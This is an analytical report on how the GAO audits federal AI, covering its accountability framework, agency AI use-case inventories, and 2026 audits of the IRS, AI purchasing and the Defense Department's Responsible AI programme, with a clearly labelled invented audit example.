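Monitoring is necessary because a system that worked at launch may stop working. "Data drift" is a change in the information going into a model, and "model drift" is a change in how that information relates to the model's predictions. One forum participant said a model trained on 2019 traffic might have been useless during the pandemic in 2020. An agency should decide in advance how much drift it will accept, record any corrections, and consider when to retire the system. It should also set conditions for extending the system to new places or tasks.

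The framework's main limitation is that it doesn't specify exact criteria or acceptable levels of performance, because the GAO says these depend on the use. That is sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for sorting mail would be alarming in a cancer test. But auditors then have to find a standard elsewhere, usually in the agency's own goals. If the agency never set a measurable goal, the auditors may only be able to recommend that it set one.

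### Generative AI and agents

The GAO does not seem to have revised the framework for generative AI or for agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. The framework's GAO product page offers only the June 2021 edition. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in the INTOSAI Journal of the international association of national audit offices, calls the framework flexible enough to adapt to new technology. This is probably true of its broader questions, since auditors can ask who is responsible for a chatbot, what it is for and how the agency monitors it, just as they would for an older system.

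The more technical practices are harder to apply. An agency that rents a large language model usually cannot document where the training data came from, because the company that built the model doesn't disclose it. The framework calls for performance measures that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible", but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Auditors would have to ask each question many times and judge the range of answers. The supplier may also update the model during the audit, so that early test results no longer apply to the system in use.

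Agents raise further questions about which files they can open, which actions they can take without approval, and whether hidden instructions in a document could mislead them. The framework includes a general practice on human supervision, but its procedures do not cover an agent's permissions, and it explicitly leaves out specific cybersecurity criteria. A short supplement on these subjects would take little effort and would help the GAO prepare for the audits in its plan.

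### An invented example: a model that flags benefit claims

In this invented example, an agency receives 1,020,000 benefit claims a year, of which 20,000 are fraudulent. A model flags suspicious claims, and the agency withholds payment on each one until an employee reviews it. Because a flag delays someone's benefits, the agency classifies the model as high-impact.

The auditors begin with governance. The agency has a written, measurable goal for the model, which is to catch at least 70% of fraudulent claims while flagging no more than 2% of honest ones. Its organization chart lists a manager who runs the model from day to day, but nobody is responsible for approving new uses for it.

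The auditors then examine the data. The agency trained the model only on claims filed online, but a year ago it started scanning paper claims and running them through the same model. The auditors compare samples and notice that paper forms often have blank fields. Online claims never do, because the website rejects incomplete forms.

On performance, the agency reports that the model is 96% accurate. This is correct but means little, because fraud is so rare that a model that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The auditors instead measure the two rates in the agency's goal by asking experienced investigators to decide which claims in random samples are fraudulent. They estimate that the model catches 15,000 of the 20,000 fraudulent claims, or 75%, which meets the goal. This estimate is rough because only about five in every 1,000 unflagged claims are fraudulent, so the auditors would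 need a large sample to count them reliably. The results for honest claims are worse.

| Honest claims | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 800,000 | 16,000 | 2% |
| Paper | 200,000 | 24,000 | 12% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4% |

Last, the auditors look at monitoring. The agency counts flags every week but does not track how many turn out to be wrong. When it added paper claims, the number of flags rose, and managers assumed the model was catching more fraud. They had set no conditions for extending the model and did not retest it.

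The main criterion in the auditors' finding is the agency's own 2% limit, supported by the requirement in M-25-21 to monitor high-impact AI for harm. The condition is that the model wrongly flags 4% of honest claims, and 12% of honest claims filed on paper. The cause that matters to the audit is that the agency extended the model without testing it, because nobody was responsible for deciding whether it was ready. Blank fields are the technical explanation for the errors. The effect is that the agency delays benefits for 20,000 more honest people a year than its limit allows.

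The GAO would recommend that the agency head stop using the model on paper claims until it meets the 2% limit for them. To prevent the same problem from recurring, it would also recommend naming an official who must see test results before approving any new use.

If OMB withdrew M-25-21 the following month, the finding would lose some of its support, but the agency's own limit would still support it. The agency would weaken the finding more if it raised that limit to 5%. The auditors would then have to argue from the program's purpose that an agency set up to pay people what they are owed should not delay one in eight honest paper claims.

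## The inventories agencies keep of their AI

A GAO team choosing what to audit across the government has to start from the agencies' own lists of their AI systems, called AI use case inventories, because auditors can't test a system they don't know about. Most published figures on how much AI the government uses also come from these lists. They are useful for finding systems, but they are a poor measure of how much agencies depend on those systems.

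### How an agency compiles its inventory

President Trump first required agencies to inventory their AI in a December 2020 executive order, and Congress wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act two years later. That law's reporting requirement runs only through 2027, according to the GAO's May 2026 report *AI in Small Business Contracting*. Unless Congress extends it, only the executive order and OMB's guidance will require agencies to report after that, and a president could withdraw both before the GAO's strategic plan ends in 2032.

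OMB's latest instructions, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), define a use case as a "specific scenario" in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Use cases are counted by task, so an agency that uses one model both to sort mail and to screen grant applications would normally have two. Agencies must list uses in development, pilots, systems in operation, and any uses they have retired since the previous inventory. They must also include AI that a contractor built or that is part of other software, and they should include a use when they are unsure whether it qualifies.

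For each use, the agency fills in up to 23 fields, including the stage of development, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the supplier, the training data, and any demographic variables in the model. A deployed high-impact use has nine more fields on risk, such as whether the agency tested the system beforehand and whether people can appeal. None of the 32 fields records how many people use the system, what it costs, or how often it is wrong.

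Agencies have less paperwork for everyday commercial tools. OMB lists 20 common uses, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents, generating code and unlocking phones with face recognition. An agency can report each of these once for all its offices, unless the use is high-impact.

Agencies had until 22 December 2025 to submit their 2025 inventories to OMB and until 28 January 2026 to publish them. The government shutdown had pushed back the original deadlines of 4 November and 2 December, FedScoop reported. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) is typical, with one file for individual uses and another for common ones. OMB reviews the submissions with agencies, then combines the public lists. But its guidance includes no instruction to compare a list with the software an agency actually runs. Unless the GAO or an inspector general investigates, everyone else has to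 rely on the agency's own claim that its list is complete.

### What agencies can leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, though the Defense Department counts its AI separately. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system.

The inventories also leave out AI used for basic or applied research, with three exceptions. An agency must report a research use if the aim is to build a tool for the agency itself, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved its move into operations. Agencies have struggled with this rule more than any other, and their changing interpretations have distorted the government-wide totals.

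An agency must report other sensitive uses to OMB but can withhold them from the public where the law allows, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB does not let agencies withhold information to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or violations of the law.

### The government-wide totals

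OMB published the latest consolidated inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. NASA and the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice account for just over half of them, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Federal agencies disclosed nearly 70% more AI use cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105%, but that rate starts from an early 2024 count of 1,757. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached 2,133 by 23 January 2025, so the lower rate is correct.

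| Year | Agencies | Use cases | Flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | No figure |
| 2024 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 |

The number of agencies for 2025 comes from Brookings, which counted those that documented individual uses of AI. OMB counts 56 agencies that submitted inventories, perhaps because it includes some that reported only common tools or no AI.

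The total number of reported use cases tripled from 2023 to 2024, but the number of agencies reporting also nearly doubled. The GAO compared the same 11 agencies in both years and found that their use cases rose from 571 to 1,110. Their generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282, although 159 of the 282 were still at the idea, purchase or development stage. The GAO had chosen these agencies because they reported using generative AI, so they may not be typical of the government.

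NASA's inventories show how much a definition can change the totals. The agency reported 390 uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. NASA officials told the GAO that the 2024 guidance had clarified what counted as research, which reduced their total. After the 2025 increase, a spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA was now including research and development uses it had not previously reported, and that its actual use of AI had not changed much. Without NASA, government-wide growth from 2024 to 2025 falls from 69% to about 51%.

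That is still fast growth, and some of it is surely real. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventories, said the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

### What a count leaves out

More than three quarters of the major agencies had each given a leading chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to OMB's Eric Ueland. An agency could report such a chatbot as a single use case. It could also put the chatbot's everyday tasks on its list of common uses, which the total of 3,611 appears to exclude. The Small Business Administration (SBA), by contrast, accounted for seven use cases in the 2025 total, although its officials told the GAO that none yet involved end users.

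About half of the entries, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots, according to a Global Government Forum (2026) article on OMB's figures. Roughly 9% were retired, and most of the rest were still in development or being bought. Agencies differ in what they list. Brookings found that some had listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI use cases, occasionally more than once, while others had left them out.

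The count of high-impact uses is a better guide to risk, but it depends on each agency's judgment. In 2024, agencies had to flag AI that affected rights or safety if it controlled or "significantly influence[d]" an outcome. Under M-25-21's newer "principal basis" test, the number of flagged uses rose, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 were still flagged in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 included nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement, among them software for triaging threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this "can be really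 hard to tell", because a person usually makes the decision using the software's output. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

Offices in the same department sometimes disagree about whether an AI tool is high-impact. The Justice Department appears to have listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, once as high-impact and once as not. Such contradictions help auditors because at least one office must have misapplied the definition.

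Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field could mean that the agency never tested the system, or only that nobody finished the form. The auditors would have to ask for the test records to find out which.

### The GAO's 2023 audit of the inventories

The GAO examined an early round of inventories in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, published in December 2023. It began the audit in April 2022 on the Comptroller General's own authority. The audit covered 23 of the 24 major agencies, leaving out the Defense Department, whose AI the GAO had recently reported on.

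The auditors obtained the lists that agencies had sent to OMB and the public versions. They checked each entry against the instructions from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology heads, and searched the data for blanks, duplicates and obvious errors. They also asked officials to explain the results.

Twenty agencies reported 1,241 AI use cases for fiscal year 2022, of which 888 were public. Almost half were only planned, and agencies said they were using AI in about 200 cases. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration reported no AI use cases.

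Only five of the 20 inventories had complete information for every entry: those of Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. The GAO found several kinds of error in the other 15.

| Problem | Agencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 13 | No stage of development or contact person |
| Invalid stage of development | 9 | Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" |
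| Research that should have been left out | 9 | 277 entries in all |
| Duplicates | 4 | Eight entries had matching names and summaries |
| Entries that were not AI | 2 | The State Department later removed 15 |

The research entries alone made up 22% of the total. Some errors were due to carelessness, but the form caused others. Veterans Affairs officials said that none of the permitted stages described their systems and that the form had no "other" option. The State Department had included research projects because it expected them to go into use eventually.

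The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. It recommended that 15 of them add the missing information to their inventories and make the data follow the instructions. The other 20 recommendations dealt with matters such as OMB's overdue guidance, agencies' plans for regulating AI, and federal job categories for AI work. Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations, three agreed in part, four took no position, and one disagreed. OMB accepted one recommendation and rejected another, saying it had already acted.

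When the GAO used the 2023 and 2024 inventories for its study of generative AI, it again found duplicates and empty fields. It judged the data reliable enough for a general overview but "not completely accurate".

### The Small Business Administration

The 2023 audit tested the entries agencies had submitted, but its methods would not have revealed a system that an agency had failed to report. The GAO's later work on the SBA shows why this limitation matters.

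The senior Democrats on the House Small Business Committee and one of its subcommittees asked the GAO about AI in small business contracting and research programs. Much of the resulting report, published on 4 May 2026, describes possible uses and risks, based partly on a panel of 11 experts. The GAO also checked SBA's inventory and found that the agency had published its first one on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the latest deadline.

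SBA adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to detect fraud in its pandemic loan programs, but officials said that from 2021 to 2023 they believed they had nothing to report. The tool estimated the risk of fraud in applications for loan forgiveness and automatically cleared those it rated low-risk. Officials missed it because they had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer. As a result, the 2023 audit recorded SBA as having no AI.

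SBA introduced an agency-wide form in 2024 and compiled an internal list of 21 uses of AI. It said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it did not. Officials could not tell the GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB. The employees responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions or procedures.

In March 2025, SBA paused all its AI uses while new managers reviewed them. When it published an inventory a year later, the list contained the seven early projects without end users. The GAO recommended that SBA write down how it will meet its reporting duties and who is responsible, and SBA agreed. This modest recommendation addresses the cause the auditors found, which was that SBA lost knowledge of its own AI when staff left.

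Four months later, SBA's inspector general found another omission from the new inventory, a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although they accepted that the model might flag loans as fraudulent. SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to collect AI uses from the whole agency and another to improve how it identifies high-impact ones.

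A House committee has approved the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, which would require SBA to report on its AI use. Legislation in Congress would also require SBA to carry out the GAO's recommendation and submit a plan within 45 days of enactment. SBA did not publish an inventory in 2024 despite agreeing to, so a legal deadline might help.

### Finding the AI that agencies have not listed

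An inventory is good evidence that an agency knows about a system, and it lists the system's purpose and often its supplier. Auditors can use it to choose systems to test, or to check whether an agency has answered the questions on risk. Following a system from year to year is harder because several agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, which has the longest list, did not give their 2025 entries unique identifiers. A renamed system can therefore look like a new one.

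Inventories are much weaker evidence that an agency does *not* use AI for something. Brookings notes that they leave out any AI used through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Software companies also add AI features to products that agencies already own. OMB's rules cover these features, but one that arrives in a routine update may go unlisted because there was no new purchase to prompt an official to list it.

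Employees may also use AI tools that their agency has not approved. All 12 agencies in the GAO's generative AI study restricted staff use in some way. Veterans Affairs, for example, prohibits staff from using public chatbots with its sensitive data. But the existence of a rule does not show how many employees follow it, and those who break it are unlikely to report their tools for the inventory.

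The GAO found a similar problem in June 2021, when it reported that most federal agencies using facial recognition in law enforcement did not track their employees' use of systems owned by states, local police or companies. It recommended that 13 agencies start tracking this use, and it says ten had done so by November 2023. To check AI inventories more generally, auditors could compare them with software contracts and network records, and question offices outside the IT department. Questioning those offices might have uncovered the SBA's loan tool years earlier.

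## What recent audits of federal AI found

Three audits from 2026 give a fair idea of the work the GAO promises in its strategic plan. For the first, published in March, the GAO looked for AI that the Internal Revenue Service had left off its inventory and found several tools that help build criminal cases. The second, from April, covers how agencies buy AI. The third came out on 14 October, about when the plan did, and covers Responsible AI, the Defense Department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy.

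The three audits mostly cover how agencies manage AI, with very little on how well it works. The auditors relied mainly on inventories, contracts, policies and officials' answers. They often found that an agency lacked people or records to keep track of its AI, but they did not measure how often any system was wrong.

### The Internal Revenue Service

Two House Democrats, Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez, asked for the IRS audit. Sewell is the ranking member of the Ways and Means Committee's oversight subcommittee. The auditors compared the IRS's AI inventories from 2022 to 2025 and checked them for blanks, possible duplicates and inconsistent dates. They also interviewed officials in the units that build, buy and use AI.

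The GAO counted 126 active AI use cases at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 in August 2022, but the actual number of uses probably tripled at most. The IRS compiled the list of 10 for public reporting, while the 126 come from a fuller internal inventory. The IRS had also started 43 other uses before August 2022 that it did not list until 2023 or later. It still adds some uses very late. It began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats in November 2022 and added it to the inventory in June 2025.

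| Purpose | In development | In operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the IRS efficiently | 45 | 14 | Translating old computer code into a modern language |
| Tax compliance and fraud | 25 | 18 | Scoring tax returns by risk |
| Serving taxpayers | 7 | 17 | Voice bots that answer tax questions |

Most of the compliance tools produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an employee decides whether to open an audit or investigation. The auditors found two exceptions, both involving identity theft. One system determines whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk. The other pauses suspicious refunds, and an employee reviews each case afterward. The bots reach far more people, with nearly 25 million taxpayer sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier.

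The IRS marked 65 of the 126 uses as sensitive, as research it did not have to report, or both. It could have made the other 61 public, but the Treasury Department, which publishes the IRS's entries, included only 25 of them in its January 2026 list of individual uses. IRS officials said that Treasury had withheld some and that the officials responsible for the systems had asked to withhold others. Such a request is not a legal ground for secrecy, so Congress could reasonably ask what the grounds were. The GAO published details of 57 uses in a supplement to the audit.

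In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would partly make up for job cuts at the IRS, FedScoop reported. The audit suggests that the cuts also made such a boom less likely. Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. The team that manages the AI inventory lost more than three quarters of its employees and contractors. An AI team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and then paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 projects. The IRS was under a hiring freeze and had not worked out which AI skills it needed, so it had no plan to replace those it had lost.

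Staff cuts elsewhere in the IRS could also weaken its AI. The agency trains its compliance models on the results of past tax audits, and with fewer employees to do audits, it will have less training data. One official told the GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit first, because there might be nobody left to do the audits.

The auditors found at least one problem in 62 inventory entries. More than a quarter of use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information such as whether the system was in operation. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025, after the inventory team lost staff. Officials defended accepting incomplete entries, saying a partial entry was better than none. That is reasonable if someone follows up on the incomplete entries, since a name and a contact person are enough to do so.

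The IRS and the GAO disagreed about how to list an IRS model that had more than one use. The IRS had built the model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units then used it to pick returns that seemed likely to break the rules. The IRS listed these as one use case because the goal was similar each time. The GAO wanted separate entries, citing the part of its AI Accountability Framework about extending a system beyond its original context. The GAO has the better argument, because a model that is harmless in research may be high-impact when it is used to decide who gets audited, and a single entry hides that difference.

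The criminal investigators' tools that were missing from the inventory came from contractors. Officials said they had not realized that the reporting rules applied to them, and planned to add seven use cases. In an earlier audit, the GAO had found that the inventory also left out AI used by ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities. The IRS officials managing that contract did not know that ID.me was using AI. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involve a contractor, but its purchasing office had not searched existing contracts for other uses of AI. The IRS already had contract-management software with an AI search function, which it had listed in its AI inventory.

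Nobody at the IRS was responsible for its AI spending as a whole. The agency had at least six AI projects for extracting data from paper tax forms, bought from different suppliers and spread across five units. Its two main AI units estimated that they spent more than $58 million on AI in fiscal year 2024. The IRS measured only the technical performance of its models, not whether they saved staff time or served its strategic goals. It therefore had little basis for choosing which projects to keep when money ran short.

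The GAO made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. One was to identify the AI skills the IRS needs and plan how to fill the gaps. Four dealt with the inventory, including a search of existing contracts. The other three were to coordinate the IRS's units, link each AI use to a strategic goal and measure the results. While reviewing the draft, the IRS published a new AI policy that clarified the rules on contractors and law enforcement, so the GAO narrowed one recommendation to cover only how the IRS communicates those rules to its staff.

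The IRS's agreement is a good sign, but the agency has a poor record of carrying out GAO recommendations. By December 2025, it had carried out two of the 16 that the GAO made in three earlier reports covering AI at the IRS.

The audit's evidence has limits. The auditors tested the whole inventory for gaps but did not verify the content of every entry. They found the missing tools through documents, interviews and related audits, so there could be many more. Much of the evidence on skills comes from officials in units that had just lost staff. They had reason to stress the damage, although the ten stalled projects are hard to dismiss as exaggeration. The audit also reports how many sessions taxpayers had with the IRS's bots, but not how often the bots answered correctly.

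### How agencies buy AI

Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property, requested the audit of AI purchasing. Both are retiring, so other members of Congress will have to follow up on the report.

The auditors studied 13 AI purchases in depth, four each at the departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They also interviewed Commerce Department officials, mainly about the department's government-wide work on AI testing. The GAO chose the purchases for their variety and says the results do not represent federal AI purchases as a whole.

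Sometimes an agency looks for AI to meet a need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted help writing local plans for reducing disaster damage, and ordered a generative AI tool to draft parts of them. In other cases, the supplier introduces the AI. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for.

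An agency that directs the purchase can decide in advance how it will test the AI, what the supplier may do with government data, and when it can refuse to pay. But planning takes time, and the technology may change before the contract is ready. Accepting what a supplier offers is much faster, especially for upgrades to commercial software. The GAO warns that the resulting contracts may contain no terms about AI, which exposes the agency to unexpected costs and to models that become less reliable over time.

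Agencies also have to choose a type of contract, and each has its drawbacks.

| Way of buying | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New contract with one supplier | Terms can fit a specific need | Can take two years, according to Veterans Affairs officials |
| Order under an existing government-wide contract | Quick, with prices already negotiated | Less room to add terms on AI |
| Agreement outside the usual purchasing rules | Flexible, and attractive to companies new to government work | Risk of less accountability and transparency |

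FEMA chose an existing contract for its planning tool because it would otherwise have missed key deadlines. As a result, it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase. The Defense Department used the third method in July 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

Most contracts in the sample were for services rather than products. The GAO found that services are often preferable because someone has to keep checking a model after delivery. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of the supplier's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did.

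Officials at all five agencies described the same six difficulties: finding technical experts, protecting data and intellectual property, working with slow purchasing procedures, defining what they needed, testing the AI, and predicting its cost. In one case, a supplier proposed to charge the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software in a new combat vehicle. Licenses for the whole fleet would have cost over $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles, and the Army refused. FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with state officials because it had not obtained the right to do so when it signed the contract.

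Maven, a military program that picks out possible targets in imagery, began without well-defined requirements because the Defense Department wanted it quickly. Officials later found they could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries because the contracts had not specified them. They have since written more precise terms into follow-on contracts.

Other agencies could learn from Maven's experience, but the auditors found that none of the four agencies whose purchases they studied systematically recorded such lessons. Veterans Affairs, for example, had tried software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. It retired the software in January 2023 after deciding that the improvement over its existing tools didn't justify the cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that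 a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing between types of home. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

The GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a shared online repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The recommendation is based on OMB's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which directs agencies to share what they know through that repository. The memorandum does not explicitly require agencies to collect lessons, but they probably need to record them before they can share them.

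The finding about policies is the most solid in the report, because the auditors could read the policies and see that the requirement was missing. But they read the versions in force in September 2025, and OMB had given agencies until the end of that December to update them. The evidence on the six difficulties is weaker. It shows what officials find hard, but not how often things go wrong or what that costs. The auditors also didn't compare similar purchases made in different ways. They wrote that it was too soon to tell which approaches would work best, so an agency can't use the report to decide between directing a purchase itself and taking what a supplier offers.

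There is also no proof yet that collecting lessons will help agencies buy better AI. A repository of vague advice would satisfy the recommendation. The GAO's examples suggest that the useful entries would be specific, such as a clause that gave an agency the right to share a model's output, or a test that exposed a weak product before anyone paid for it.

### Responsible AI in the Defense Department

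The GAO began its Defense Department audit because the Senate committee report on the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization bill required it to review how the department carries out and oversees its Responsible AI guidance.

The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. A May 2021 memorandum set six "tenets" for applying them, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes for each stage of a system's life. According to the GAO, the department always meant Responsible AI to speed up AI adoption as well as make AI safer, because it reasoned that people who trust a system are less hesitant to use it.

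The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the department's components, such as the Army or the Defense Intelligence Agency, carry it out. The CDAO reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the department moved it down a level to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

CDAO officials said components had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, but that the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The auditors surveyed ten components about one use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The cases included automatic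 target recognition and AI agents.

| What components reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in their guidance | 7 |
| Would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Had identified the system's operational risks | 6 |

The other three components did not know whether they would monitor the outputs. Four components said that none of the requirements for their system matched the department's tenets. More components had a committee than had identified what could go wrong with the system they described. Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their models.

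The department has a working council where components can discuss such problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Four components told the auditors they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble getting examples of good practice from other components while setting up its own oversight. The council resumed meeting but still had no charter defining its role or how often it meets, so it could easily lapse again.

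The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The department had approved the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, in 2023. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was reorganizing. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort that the department had set out four years earlier were still incomplete.

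The GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email but, according to EconoTimes, set no date for completing them.

The GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and staffing. The department has carried out six of the seven recommendations the GAO made in a 2022 report. The remaining one was to define the role of each part of the department when they work together on AI. The department agreed in 2022, but by August 2025 it had not published the necessary directive. The DoD Office of Inspector General also found that delays in issuing basic documents had left the CDAO's role unclear to the rest of the department.

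The GAO made its three staffing recommendations in December 2023, when it reported that the department could not fully identify which of its employees worked on AI. As of September 2025, the department had partly addressed one and completed none. It had planned to label its AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. The request to Congress is understandable, because a charter and a list of job codes are modest requests, and a department that hasn't produced them in several years may need a legal deadline.

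The survey's ten cases cannot represent the other 368 or more. The components described their own systems, and an official who said that a system's outputs would be monitored was describing a plan. The survey closed in August 2025, so it could not capture the effects of the strategy that the department adopted in January 2026.

### The department's case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The department is to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting" projects, which range from drone swarms to a chatbot platform for three million staff, require monthly progress reports. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not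 set by statute.

The memorandum also redefines Responsible AI, telling the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. New contracts must allow the department "any lawful use" of AI. The memorandum does not mention the 2020 ethical principles, although it instructs the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new directions.

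Commercial AI models improve so quickly that a department that takes two years to sign a contract will probably get something out of date. In the GAO's audit of AI purchasing, officials at all five agencies said that traditional procedures were too slow for AI. Army officials told the auditors that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit the technology. If a rival's forces can update their software in weeks, soldiers may die because of a delay that seemed prudent. In a speech that the Air Force's Air University reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing would now count as "operational risks".

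Fast deployment could also reveal faults that a long review on paper would miss. The strategy calls for small teams that give users AI, collect their feedback within days and then update the software. AI may also speed up office work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, credits AI with drastically reducing the time needed to write reports that Congress requires, Fortune (2026) reported. The number of such reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

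The memorandum's weakest claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It offers no evidence for this as a general rule, and the balance surely depends on the system. Mistakes by target recognition software can kill the wrong people, while a drafting tool's mistakes waste some time. The memorandum requires metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not for how often a system fails.

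Much of what the GAO asked for would not slow anyone down. A council with a charter could spread one service's solution to the others, and seven more specialists could help projects get through reviews faster. The strategy directs components to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI talent, so it is odd that the Responsible AI Division expects to leave its posts empty. Some critics of the Pentagon's slowness also defend its safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that China is adopting military AI at an increasing pace, but also argues that human oversight and accountability, which it says the Trump administration has embraced, guard against catastrophic risks.

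The emphasis on speed did not cause all the problems that the auditors found. The council stopped meeting more than a year before the strategy came out, and the GAO first asked for clear roles in 2022. But the strategy may make such problems harder to fix, because most Responsible AI guidance is department policy, which the Barrier Removal Board can waive. The board could not waive a law, which gives Congress another reason to consider the GAO's request.

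### What the audits have in common and where they differ

All three audits found a shortage of specialists. The IRS lost many of the people who built and tracked its AI, officials at every agency in the purchasing audit said they struggled to find technical experts, and most positions in the Responsible AI Division were vacant. Agencies also lost knowledge when people left or moved to other work. Most of the 14 recommendations are therefore for an agency to write something down or assign someone to do it. The agencies accepted all 14, perhaps partly because such recommendations are hard to refuse.

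The audits were also slow, taking about 23 months for the IRS, 18 for purchasing and 25 for the Defense Department. All three began in 2024, so the presidency and the main AI rules changed during the audits. Findings about staffing and record-keeping can remain fairly useful after such changes, but measurements of a particular model's accuracy would have become outdated much faster, which may be one reason the GAO did not attempt any.

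The IRS audit has the firmest numbers because it covers one agency's whole inventory rather than a handful of examples, though its count of missing entries may be too low. The other two audits cover more of the government but provide weaker evidence about it. The audits also differ in the standards they can hold agencies to. The IRS had broken its own written policy by leaving AI out of its inventory. The Defense Department had fallen behind on a plan that its leaders were already replacing, so it could meet some of the GAO's criticism by dropping the unfinished tasks. That helps explain why the GAO turned to Congress only in the defense audit.

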